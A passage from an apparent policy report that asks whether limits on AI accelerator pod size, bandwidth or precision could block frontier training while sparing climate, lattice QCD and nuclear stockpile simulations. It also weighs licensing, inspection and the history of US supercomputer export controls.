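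Radiation takes up most of the memory. A code describes a moving material with a few values per cell, such as density and energy. For radiation, it may also have to store how much is travelling in each direction at each energy. Livermore told the National Academies that its fluid codes need 0.1 to 1 kB per cell, while its codes that track radiation this way need 40 to 240 kB.

Like climate models, nuclear stockpile codes exchange halos, and some also need global sums. One Los Alamos code uses smaller cells where conditions change quickly, so it must also keep moving work between processors.

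Livermore's figures allow a rough estimate of the traffic. Suppose each accelerator holds a cube of 80 cells on a side, with 100 kB per cell, and takes one second to compute a step. It then sends half of the data in each boundary cell to the neighbouring accelerator.

| | Limit A (as a hard cap) | Limit B | Limit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the pod | 16 | 128 | 72 |
| Data leaving the pod each step | 13 GB | 51 GB | 35 GB |
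| Time to send it | 4 seconds | 5 days | 4.6 minutes |
| Slowdown | 5 times | 410,000 times | 280 times |

These estimated slowdowns are worse than those for the ICON climate model but much milder than those for lattice QCD. The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of several, because the laboratories do not publish how much data their codes exchange. The closest measurements come from the Red Storm experiment described earlier, but it cut bandwidth only fourfold, far less than even limit C would.

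A pod of 128 accelerators would need 51 GB/s in each direction to run at full speed. This is less than half of what training Llama 3.1 405B needed, but a developer could fit training into that bandwidth with modest compression.

### What would fit in one pod

The laboratories also told the National Academies how large their simulations are. They call the rare, very large ones hero calculations.

| Simulation | Computer | Running time | Memory | Memory as a multiple of limit B's pod |
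|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, two-dimensional | 4–32 nodes of an ordinary cluster | 1 hour to 1 week | 0.1–2 TB | 0.01–0.2 |
| Small, three-dimensional | 10–100 nodes of an ordinary cluster | 1 day to 2 weeks | 1.3–13 TB | 0.1–1.3 |
| Larger, three-dimensional | 100–1,000 nodes of Sierra, or 1,000–2,000 of Trinity | 10–100 hours | 64–256 TB | 6–25 |
| Livermore hero calculation | 512 nodes of Sierra | 2 months | 33 TB | 3 |
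| Livermore hero calculation | 3,250 nodes of Sierra | 6 days | 104 TB | 10 |
| Los Alamos hero calculation | 4,990 nodes of Trinity | 3–4 months | 600 TB | 59 |

Memory capacity is a bigger obstacle than speed. The two-month Livermore run used about 2,000 of Sierra's V100 GPUs, which date from 2017, and a pod of 128 H100s would need three times as much memory to hold it. Even with that memory, the run would take nine months. These codes do little arithmetic for the data they handle, so their speed depends largely on how quickly the chips read memory, and 128 H100s read it about a quarter as fast as those 2,000 V100s. The six-day run would take about five months.

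Laboratories also run the same simulation many times with slightly different inputs to estimate how close a weapon is to failing. Separate pods could share this work if each simulation were small. But the National Academies caution that scientists do not fully know where their simpler models stop being accurate, so they still need some large simulations to find out.

A rule that covered only AI chips would not have affected many of these jobs, because Trinity and the ordinary clusters had no GPUs. The newest machines do have GPUs. El Capitan's chips combine a CPU and a GPU, and Nvidia says the next Los Alamos machine, Mission, will have its Rubin GPUs as well as 2,300 separate CPUs.

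### Are the present machines enough?

The case for stopping at today's machines is that the weapons already work. The National Academies report that all recent assessments gave high confidence in the existing stockpile. They also cite studies that found that several decades of ageing had no measurable effect on plutonium's properties. The United States maintained its weapons through the late 1990s with computers like ASCI Red, and one pod of 128 H100s can do over 4,000 times as many 64-bit operations a second as ASCI Red could.

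The laboratories disagree, and told the National Academies that even their largest calculations left out detail their experts wanted. Including it would take months or years of computing and 5 to 10 petabytes of memory, roughly the total in 500 to 1,000 of limit B's pods. The Academies' committee concluded that demand would exceed what the planned machines, including El Capitan, could supply. Much of its evidence came from laboratories that would receive the new machines, although the memory limits they described are real.

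Official plans assume continued growth. The Department of Energy has requested $27.4 billion for weapons work in 2027, 35% more than in 2026, and is running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once. It has budgeted $250 million each for Mission and a successor to El Capitan, with most of the spending on the successor due between 2028 and 2030. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says Mission will do only classified work, while a sister machine called Vision, with similar AI capabilities, will do unclassified research. NNSA expects to have both fully running by 2028.

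These plans leave open how much computing power stockpile stewardship needs. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that NNSA had not fully assessed what the programme's scientific workforce and research would cost. NNSA's administrator also told Congress that the agency would now focus on producing weapons and no longer define itself solely by scientific stewardship (Williams, 2026).

The effect of a cap probably depends on whether the laboratories are maintaining old weapons or designing new ones. Existing machines seem adequate for weapons that stay close to their tested designs. The argument for more computing is strongest for new designs, because simulating them takes a code further from its test data. Freezing the laboratories' computers at their present size would therefore mostly restrict new weapons, while dividing those computers into pods would also harm the maintenance of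 old ones.

### The other nuclear powers

Other countries publish much less. France last tested in 1996 and replaced testing with its Simulation programme, run by its atomic energy commission, the CEA. One of the CEA's supercomputers, EXA1-HE, uses the same Nvidia GH200 chips as JUPITER. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment has its own supercomputers and shares an experimental site with France. Russia's main weapons laboratory, at Sarov, has supercomputers, but Russia does not disclose how much computing it devotes to weapons. In 2015, the United States restricted technology sales to four Chinese supercomputing institutions because it believed they were helping with nuclear weapons work.

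The same caps might affect these countries differently. The United States carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), so its scientists have the most test data for checking a simple simulation code. China carried out only about 45. Its scientists might need more detailed simulations to reach the same confidence, or might want new tests more than American scientists do.

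### Would a cap bring back nuclear tests?

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), 188 countries have signed it and 179 have ratified it. It is not in force because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, Russia and China, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. The major nuclear powers have voluntarily refrained from testing.

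That restraint has weakened. In late 2025, President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that he gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that officials did not make clear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny. The Arms Control Association said in October 2026 that no state was openly violating the test ban treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations.

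The US government is still budgeting as if explosive nuclear tests will not resume. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) found no separate budget for them in the 2027 request, and the Department of Energy is paying for ways to certify new components without them.

A cap on simulation could give supporters of testing a technical argument. If the laboratories could no longer vouch for an ageing or modified warhead, they might tell the president that only a nuclear test could show whether it works. A cap could also make very small secret tests more tempting. The Arms Control Association warns that such tests could escape detection, because inspectors cannot demand site visits until the test-ban treaty is in force.

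But computing power alone has not protected the moratorium. Trump threatened to resume testing when El Capitan was already the world's fastest computer, citing other countries' alleged tests. There are also strong reasons not to test that are unrelated to simulation. In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), specialists argue that American tests would prompt other countries to test too and let them catch up in nuclear knowledge. A cap that left today's machines intact would probably have little effect on the decision to test. A cap that divided them into pods could matter more, especially if a serious fault appeared in a warhead.

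### Inspecting a classified computer

El Capitan could train a model close to the frontier in about three months, so other states would want to know how its operators use it. But the programs it runs, their input data and their results are secret. Even a list of jobs could reveal which weapon a laboratory was worried about and when.

This rules out the most informative checks. Scher and Thiergart describe rerunning part of a computer's declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but a weapons laboratory could not hand over its codes for that. Their simplest method for locating AI chips is to have foreign inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Inspections work best if governments keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, but stockpile computers are already on such sites.

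AI computing and nuclear weapons work are also moving closer together. The Department of Energy wants $70 million in 2027 for secure AI computing for NNSA, and NNSA has chosen a company for an AI data centre project at Savannah River, which also processes tritium for nuclear weapons.

Even American overseers lack full access to nuclear sites, and foreign inspectors could expect less. Neugeboren (2026) writes in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that officials denied a federal safety board unredacted reports, schedules of hazardous activities and operational databases from the Nevada nuclear site.

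Limited access may still be possible. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites in October 2026. Counting El Capitan's chips would reveal little, because its size and speed are already public. Allowing such a count would be a bigger concession for Russia or China.

### Possible compromises

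A full exemption would protect stockpile stewardship and require no inspection, but any nuclear power could then build an AI training cluster and call it a weapons computer. The exemption would also become more dangerous as the laboratories bought newer machines.

A declared ceiling for each nuclear power would prevent that growth. A ceiling on 64-bit speed would suit the simulations but leave a loophole for AI. A laboratory that used H100s to match El Capitan's 64-bit peak of about 2.8 exaflops would have nearly twice its 16-bit speed. A ceiling on 16-bit speed would close the loophole, but states would still have to agree on a level. If every nuclear power could match El Capitan, the agreement would permit several new machines able to train near-frontier models.

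Laboratories could instead use processors that are poor at the low-precision arithmetic used in AI. They already have a reason to want such chips, since the National Academies doubt that processors designed for AI will suit weapons codes. China's LineShine does only about four times as many operations at 16-bit precision as at 64-bit, compared with 16 times for El Capitan. If El Capitan had LineShine's ratio, 10^26 training operations would take ten months instead of three. If it could do only 64-bit arithmetic, it would take just under four years to reach 10^26, but two weeks to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. Custom chips would therefore slow training but not prevent it. They would also be expensive and conflict with NNSA's own plans to use AI.

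Inspectors could also stay outside the computer hall and check only its electricity supply and external cables. El Capitan uses about 30 megawatts, so a second machine of that size would be hard to hide on the same supply. Inspectors could also confirm that no fast links connected the hall to other clusters, but they could not tell what the computer was doing. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise training from anyone who only measured power. Temporary access to the code might help inspectors, but it is unacceptable for stockpile simulation. Staff could also carry training data in and a finished model out on disks, without using the external cables.

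The most workable arrangement seems to be a ceiling on 16-bit speed near the level of existing machines, enforced by outside checks on power and cables. The laboratories could keep their fast internal networks and their secrets. Other states would have to accept that each weapons laboratory might secretly train one model using about 10^26 operations every few months, though it would have to pause its largest weapons simulations to do so.

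## Can any threshold separate frontier training from legitimate work?

A limit on the bandwidth between pods can separate frontier training from serving text, but not from simulation. Kilometre-scale climate models, nuclear stockpile codes and lattice QCD all need much more bandwidth than the kinds of training that use the least bandwidth, so a limit strict enough to stop training would stop them too. A limit on pod size works slightly better, though the largest simulations still need clusters big enough to train a strong model. Arithmetic precision is the most promising other way to tell training from simulation, but most chips now in use are fast at both high and low precision.

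### Bandwidth on one scale

The table shows the estimated data rate that a pod of 128 accelerators would need in each direction to work at full speed. The last column compares each estimate with the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart allow for training with communication-saving methods.

| Workload | Bandwidth needed | Multiple of communication-saving training |
|---|---|---|
| Serving text (Scher and Thiergart's estimate) | 0.085 MB/s | 0.006 |
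| Serving text with faster software | 1.8 MB/s | 0.13 |
| Communication-saving training | 13.1 MB/s | 1 |
| Serving images | 22 MB/s | 1.7 |
| Analysing particle collisions | 120 MB/s | 9 |
| Climate model with 1.25 km cells (ICON) | 3 GB/s | 230 |
| Nuclear stockpile simulation | 51 GB/s | 3,900 |
| Ordinary pretraining | 131 GB/s | 10,000 |
| Lattice QCD | 727 GB/s | 55,000 |

The figure for ordinary pretraining comes from Llama 3.1 405B, and the figure for DeepSeek-R1 is nearly the same. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that R1's gradients would take up 1.34 TB per training step. If a step took ten seconds, each copy of the model would have to send and receive about 134 GB/s.

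The figure for communication-saving training is less certain, and it would be higher for a larger model. A model with 6 trillion parameters and the same time per step would need about 194 MB/s, a fifteenth of what ICON needs. The estimate for ICON could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, but even its low end, 0.75 GB/s, is well above 194 MB/s. Better estimates are therefore unlikely to show that this kind of training needs more bandwidth than ICON.

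At the lower end of the scale, the gap in bandwidth between serving and training is fairly narrow. Communication-saving training needs 13.1 MB/s, and text serving with faster software needs about a seventh of that. A limit of 2 MB/s would therefore allow the text serving but slow the training only about sevenfold, when Scher and Thiergart want a hundredfold slowdown. Limit B achieves the hundredfold slowdown, but text fits under it only if operators compress each token to about one bit. Images need more bandwidth than communication-saving training does, so no limit on speed alone can allow images and stop that training. Limit C's 125 MB/s is also more than the training needs, so Limit C relies heavily on its random router to prevent training.

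A limit of 1.3 GB/s would be a reasonable compromise for climate research if developers could train only in the ordinary way. It would make ordinary pretraining about 100 times slower, while ICON would run only 2.3 to 3.3 times slower, depending on how much it could compute while data were in transit. Stockpile simulations would run about 40 times slower and lattice QCD about 560 times slower. But training methods that save communication need only a hundredth of that bandwidth, so the limit would not slow a developer who used them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that such methods, and reinforcement learning, narrow the gap between training and serving.

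### Pod size

A pod-size limit is easier to compare with what scientists need, because many simulations only fit in memory on pods above a certain size. The next table lists the uses that become practical at each pod size, measured in H100s. Its training times assume that chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed, as Scher and colleagues do in the MIRI draft.

| H100s in the pod | Uses that become practical | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
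|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | AI weather models, including their training; molecular simulations of up to 3 million atoms; DeepSeek-V3, at a higher cost | 2 years | 200 years |
| 72 | 10 km climate models; most lattice QCD measurements; cheap serving of DeepSeek-V3 | 5 months | 44 years |
| 128 | Language models with 6 trillion parameters; climate models with cells of about 5.5 km | 3 months | 25 years |
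| 1,000 | Generating small QCD lattices; the smallest of the published hero calculations for nuclear weapons | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Kilometre-scale climate models; larger QCD lattices; the largest published weapons calculation | 1 day | 4 months |

Raising the limit from 16 to 128 H100s would allow most commercial uses and a lot of science. Raising it again to 1,000 would help fewer users, and kilometre-scale ICON still wouldn't fit because it needs at least 2,048 chips. A cluster of 2,048 H100s could do 10^26 training operations in about a year and a half. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

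Whether a cap of 1,000 is strict enough depends on which models an agreement is meant to prevent. One pod at that cap would pass the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, but it would need more than 30 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the cap would be a serious obstacle to anyone attempting a training run that large. O'Gara and colleagues write that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s, so even a cap of 10,000 would be far below their normal practice.

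The cap would also have to count H100-equivalents rather than chips, because a thousand of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs could reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over four months.

A 2023 US executive order set a threshold that combined total capacity with link speed. It required cloud companies to report clusters with more than 10^20 operations a second and networking above 100 Gbit/s, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. None of the five exascale supercomputers reaches 10^20 operations a second, even in 16-bit arithmetic. The fastest of them by that measure, Aurora, peaks at 5.3 × 10^19. Argonne's planned Solstice machine would pass the threshold, with about 2.5 × 10^20.

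That threshold would therefore exempt today's scientific machines, but it would also exempt El Capitan, which could do 10^26 training operations in one to three months, depending on training precision and efficiency. The link-speed criterion would not distinguish among these machines, since all five have links faster than 100 Gbit/s. A loose threshold was acceptable for an order that only required reports, but it would be a much weaker basis for a ban.

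### Precision and memory

Simulations mostly use 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses lower precision, and American export rules already set different thresholds for different precisions. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the 2022 rules define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet.

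About 2,900 H100s would meet the 64-bit part of that definition, so the definition covers AI clusters as well as scientific machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, has faced the same overlap in classifying computers. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) agrees that some products could fall under both its entry for 64-bit processors and its entry for lower precision.

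Numerical precision would be more useful as a condition for an exemption. An agreement could exempt any scientific cluster whose chips are fast only in 64-bit arithmetic, the option described for weapons laboratories. A cluster of 10,000 H100s limited to 64-bit arithmetic would need about 19 years to do 10^26 training operations, compared with four months in 8-bit. No bandwidth limit slows training that much without also restricting the links that simulations use.

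An H100 does both the low-precision arithmetic used to train AI models and the high-precision arithmetic that many simulations need, and a restriction added later would have to survive the chip owner's attempts to remove it. Ansari notes that H100s already contain counters that record floating-point operations, instructions and data transfers. But chip designers built these counters for debugging and made them accessible through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed ways to meter a chip against a determined adversary. New chips without low-precision circuits would be more secure, but they would serve some scientists less well, because lattice physicists do much of their work in 32-bit arithmetic and many laboratories want to run AI models on the same machines as their simulations.

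Memory is a worse test, because simulation again needs more than training does. During training, one copy of Llama 3.1 405B ran on 128 H100s, which have about 10 TB of memory in total. The published hero calculations for nuclear weapons need 33 to 600 TB. A cap on total memory would block those calculations even if it were set well above what training a large model needs.

Regulators have recently used memory bandwidth as a threshold instead. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on chip exports to China, but only for chips below a set processing performance and with less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its B200, at about 8,000 GB/s, does not. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that faster memory lets developers train larger models and use designs such as mixtures of experts.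 Faster memory also speeds up almost everything else in the bandwidth table, including weapons codes and the serving of language models. Limiting it would therefore slow legitimate work as well as training.

### The shape and rhythm of the traffic

Simulations mostly exchange halos between neighbours, while training has to combine the gradients of every group. A network that connects each pod only to a few neighbours could therefore carry halos at full speed.

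Such a network would not stop training. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often average gradients by passing them around a ring, in which each member sends data only to the next. Google trains its largest models on TPUs, which have direct links to only a few neighbouring chips. But the network would hamper some simulations. ICON's ocean model needs sums over the whole globe, and molecular simulations need wide communication to calculate long-range electrical forces. Global sums involve so little data that a separate low-bandwidth network could carry them, provided its delays were short, but calculating the long-range forces requires more bandwidth.

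Timing differs more clearly. ICON completes a step in about 0.07 seconds and exchanges halos several times within it. Lattice QCD exchanges data about 1,400 times a second, by the earlier estimate. Llama's training groups exchanged gradients about once every six seconds. An inspector with a fast enough monitor could easily tell these patterns apart if the operator did nothing to hide them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor, which took a reading every 15 seconds, would show only an average. They say millisecond precision would probably require custom equipment and would significantly raise the cost.

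### Classifying jobs automatically

Software can combine several of these signals. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing cluster identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers used power consumption, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the accelerators were. The share of instructions that multiply and add numbers could be another clue, because AI programs consist almost entirely of these operations.

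Ansari writes that power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

A classifier could be a useful first filter at a cooperative scientific centre, although even a small error rate could produce many false alarms. The Frontier supercomputer ran about 332,000 multi-node jobs in its main programmes in 2024. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of them, inspectors would receive about 45 false alarms a day. They could ignore most of these because the jobs are far too small to matter, and they would have months to notice a real training run.

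Classifiers would be much less reliable against a government trying to cheat. Ansari found no systematic test of them against operators who deliberately disguise their work, and accuracy falls when training is spread over several cloud providers. An operator who knew which signals inspectors relied on could imitate a simulation's timing and power use, or run a real simulation alongside the training.

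Inspectors would learn more from the data itself. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe network taps that record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, so that inspectors can rerun the work on other machines and compare the results. This check is realistic for a climate model whose code is public, but not for secret weapons codes.

### The link-speed limit of 2022

The United States has used link speed to identify AI chips, but dropped the test after a year. The October 2022 export rule covered chips that exceeded a performance threshold and could transfer at least 600 GB/s in total to and from other chips, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia could therefore keep a chip's arithmetic fast and sell it in China with slower links. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says Nvidia designed its chips for China around this limit. The Bureau of Industry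 and Security concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. According to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the October 2023 revision dropped link speed and relied on total processing performance and on performance density, which compares a chip's performance with its size. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips.

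DeepSeek's experience supports that conclusion. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had made to comply with the 2022 limit.

This failure is stronger evidence that the limit was set too high than that link limits can't work. At 600 GB/s in both directions combined, a single chip could carry more than twice the traffic that a whole pod of 128 H100s needs to exchange gradients in ordinary pretraining. The pod limits under discussion are thousands to millions of times lower and apply to the whole pod. But the episode shows that a manufacturer can quickly redesign a product to fall just below a published limit, with little effect on its customers' training.

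### The rising limits on supercomputers

The United States had to keep raising the threshold in its earlier export controls on supercomputers as ordinary hardware improved. From the 1990s, it measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export the fastest ones to countries such as China and Russia. In 1996, the limit for civilian buyers in those countries was 7,000 MTOPS. It reached 28,000 in August 2000 and rose from 85,000 to 190,000 in January 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold. A single H100 performs well over a hundred times as many operations per second as the 2002 limit allowed.

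Buyers could also avoid the limit by joining smaller machines. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from uncontrolled parts, two and a half times the limit at the time. It includes a photograph of one in India, a country subject to the controls. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". Los Alamos officials said a cluster was easier to build than to operate, because users had to do by hand much of the scheduling and data handling that a manufacturer's software would normally do.

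The government sometimes raised the limit before ordinary hardware had caught up. It justified the 2002 increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers of about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The government had relied on what the industry told it and had done no formal study of its own. Commercial pressure could likewise lead regulators to loosen a limit on pods before users needed the change.

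Officials also disagreed about whether a cluster was as good as a single large computer. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 found that a cluster did not provide comparable capabilities, but the State Department argued in 2002 that clustering had made the controls ineffective. Much of the difference in capability came from how well the machines could work together. Better networks later removed that difference, and all five of today's exascale supercomputers are clusters.

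The unit of measurement also became obsolete. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that government and industry experts told GAO in 2000 that MTOPS no longer described how well new processors performed, and that by 2006 the government had replaced it with weighted teraflops. The limit kept rising in the new unit, and a company commenting on the 2022 chip rule gave it as 29 weighted teraflops, soon to become 70.

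Limits on pods would address the weakness that clusters exposed, because they restrict how machines are joined together rather than how fast each one is. They would still need regular revision. Operators would have good reasons to ask for more bandwidth as chips got faster and models grew, but inspectors would have good reasons to allow less as training methods improved. The supercomputer limits faced mainly pressure to loosen, and they were only ever raised.

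## Could licences or shared facilities spare tightly coupled science?

Licences or shared facilities could keep the largest climate and particle-physics simulations running, but every exempted machine would also be ready to train AI models. Three machines with 20,000 H100s each could together do 10^26 training operations in 90 days. A few international centres would be safer than many national licences, because to misuse one, a government would have to seize a machine that other states also ran and monitored.

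### Licences, windows and shared centres

A licence would let one named machine keep its fast links for a stated purpose. A regulator would record the machine's chips and cables and approve its programs, and inspectors would check that it ran only those programs. Each licensed country would keep its own cluster.

Ordinary pods could run at full speed for limited windows. Scher and Thiergart's switch would normally limit each pod's connection to 1 Mbit/s, and inspectors would allow the fast setting during an approved simulation. ICON's record run would need 160 pods of 128 accelerators, and at that scale the model could simulate about 28 years in a ten-week window. The same number of H100s, 20,480, could do nearly 4 × 10^25 training operations in that time. That is almost 40 times the MIRI draft's prohibition threshold, so inspectors would have to check what the pods were running as well as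 the switch setting.

A state leaving the agreement could also flip the switch within minutes. Removing the cables between windows would be safer but more expensive. If fitting and removing them took two weeks each, every ten-week simulation would leave the pods idle for four weeks. Those four weeks would cost about $21 million at the earlier middle price of $1.50 per H100-equivalent hour, and removing the cables would add only two weeks to breakout time.

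With shared centres, several states would jointly own a few large machines and scientists would apply for time on them. All other accelerators would stay in pods.

### What the MIRI draft offers

Scher and colleagues' draft already contains most of the provisions a licence would need. Each state would have 120 days to register its large clusters, listing every chip's type, location and interconnects, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared work.

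The technical body could also restrict numerical precision to separate AI from other work, so it could limit a climate computer's low-precision arithmetic instead of its links. But the draft's explicit exceptions are for AI training in areas such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, and it has no separate licence for simulation.

Some provisions would be awkward for scientists. States would try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, which would be hard with El Capitan because each of its chips combines a CPU and a GPU. Scher and colleagues accept that this separation may not be worth the inconvenience. Operators would have to switch off any AI hardware that inspectors could not adequately verify. Each member of the executive council, initially the United States and China, could veto the technical body's decisions, so either country could block a rival's licence.

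### Checking a simulation without revealing its code

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of AI chips. Security features in the chips could record their activity, taps could copy the data passing between them, and sensors could measure their power use for comparison with the declared work. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

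Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Using network data to prove that a cluster ran only its declared work is an open problem. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They might work better at a university centre than at a closed laboratory, because hundreds of the centre's users would notice if their jobs stopped for three months.

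In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre. Both sides would check its hardware and software, then use it for computations that reveal only an agreed result. An operator could submit secret simulation code, and inspectors would learn whether it reproduced the licensed machine's work without seeing the code.

A rough calculation suggests that such reruns need not take much computing. Suppose inspectors check a machine of 20,000 H100s at 200 random moments over 90 days. At each check, they copy the memory of every chip without warning, copy it again a minute later, and rerun that minute in the trusted centre. A cheater would need about 2% of the machine's time to perform 10^24 training operations over that period, and the chance that all 200 checks would miss this is about 1%.

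Each copy of ICON's atmosphere would take up about 3 TB, and the whole set 1.2 PB, using the earlier count of 12.5 variables per cell. Rerunning 200 minutes would take about 15 hours on 2,048 chips, the fewest that can hold the model. The scheme would fail if the operator could swap a simulation into memory before the copy was complete. Inspectors would also have to tolerate small differences in the rerun's results, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, and weather models amplify such errors.

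A match would prove that the declared program ran, but not that the program was a simulation. Experts could read a public climate code to check. If the code were secret, the trusted centre would need its own test for hidden training, and the owner would have to trust the centre with the code.

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could within five years if they made a serious effort. They think states can already verify agreements to pool resources, because international institutions usually give their members enough information to detect misuse. States could therefore probably set up shared centres sooner than a reliable system of national licences.

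### The safeguards of the 1980s

The closest precedent for a licence is the Supercomputer Safeguard Plan, which the United States and Japan negotiated in 1984 to control sales to other countries. Johnston (1998) explains in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that these controls worked at first because a buyer could hardly obtain or run a supercomputer in secret. The machines were few and large, and they needed long-term support from their makers.

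*High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian study from the early 1990s by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, lists the conditions that a later version of the rules placed on the use of a machine. Nationals of restricted countries could not enter the computer room, and the operator strictly controlled passwords and the choice of programs. The machine could have no network connection or remote terminals. Staff recorded how each program ran and inspected the usage logs every day.

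Today's scientists would find the ban on networks especially hard to accept, because most of them use supercomputers remotely. Goodman and colleagues also report that inspectors had trouble telling applications apart as they ran, a problem that is still unsolved for network taps.

The study describes an early form of pod. Some parallel computers used transputers, processors with built-in communication links. Goodman and colleagues suggest circuit boards on which the links stop before the edge, so that processors on one board could work together but not communicate with those on another.

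### The Cray sold to India

India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that the machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150 hours. American officials feared that India would use it for weapons or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union.

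Negotiators took a year to reach a tentative agreement on safeguards. Its details were secret, but observers believed the United States had dropped its demands to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, which India saw as violations of its sovereignty. President Reagan told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi in March 1987 that the agreement was a satisfactory basis for the sale, according to a letter in the National Security Archive (1987).

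The two governments signed in October 1987, after India accepted a smaller machine. The Los Angeles Times article *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that India had asked for a two-processor Cray and got a single-processor one for $20 million. In a letter to Reagan that month, also in the National Security Archive, Gandhi said he hoped for a quick upgrade.

The safeguards seem to have restricted the machine to its stated purpose. It was under direct American security at the weather centre in New Delhi until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). In May 1992, Indian newspapers complained that the centre had turned away engineers who wanted to use the machine for urgent calculations on combat aircraft and missiles (Auerbach, 1993, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*). Cray cited those complaints as proof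 that the safeguards worked. They are good evidence that the guards enforced the rules at least once, though Cray had an obvious interest in further sales.

A second sale failed because US officials could not agree on safeguards. Cray had built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but officials argued for two years about how to stop India from using it for nuclear weapons and missiles. India withdrew in December 1992. By then the technology was 11 years old and nobody else wanted the computer, so Cray used it to test spare parts.

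A two-year delay would be at least as damaging now, because a new generation of AI chips appears about every two years. A licensing body would need a deadline for decisions, and perhaps automatic approval if it missed the deadline, though that could let a risky machine through.

### India's own machines

India also began to build its own supercomputers. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, dates the start of India's parallel-computing programme to 1988. IIT Kanpur's *C-DAC's PARAM* (2019) attributes the programme to America's refusal to sell India a Cray for weather forecasting. That is only partly true, since India had bought a smaller Cray for that purpose. The programme also began before the Bangalore sale collapsed, so that dispute cannot have caused it.

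Indian engineers built the Param within three years, on a budget of $10 million, by linking up to 256 small, widely available computers. Auerbach reports that by 1993 the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, although far less powerful than Cray's best machines. It cost $350,000, and its 14 buyers included two Russian research institutes. India could also use its own computers for nuclear work without restriction.

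The Param was a weaker substitute for tightly coupled work than those figures suggest, because its users had to adapt their programs to it. A former Param engineer who had joined Cray's parent company told Martin and Raghuram that the weather centre's program ran on the Param with inexact results and poor speed-up. The head of the Indian project replied that the machine had met its benchmarks. Both men were selling computers, but the head of computing at India's main nuclear research centre also wanted a Cray for fast jobs, because his own parallel machines had to be modified for such jobs.

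American policy had meanwhile loosened. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* reports that IBM installed a supercomputer at the same Bangalore institute in 1994 and had upgraded it to about four times its original speed by June 1997. The refusal therefore delayed the institute by only a few years. The Indian programme has lasted, and India's Department of Science and Technology says the country inaugurated three more Param systems in September 2024.

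A government that was refused a licence under an AI agreement could respond in the same way, perhaps using CPUs like those in China's LineShine. It would then have a large computer outside the agreement's rules and less reason to cooperate with inspectors.

### What the auditors found

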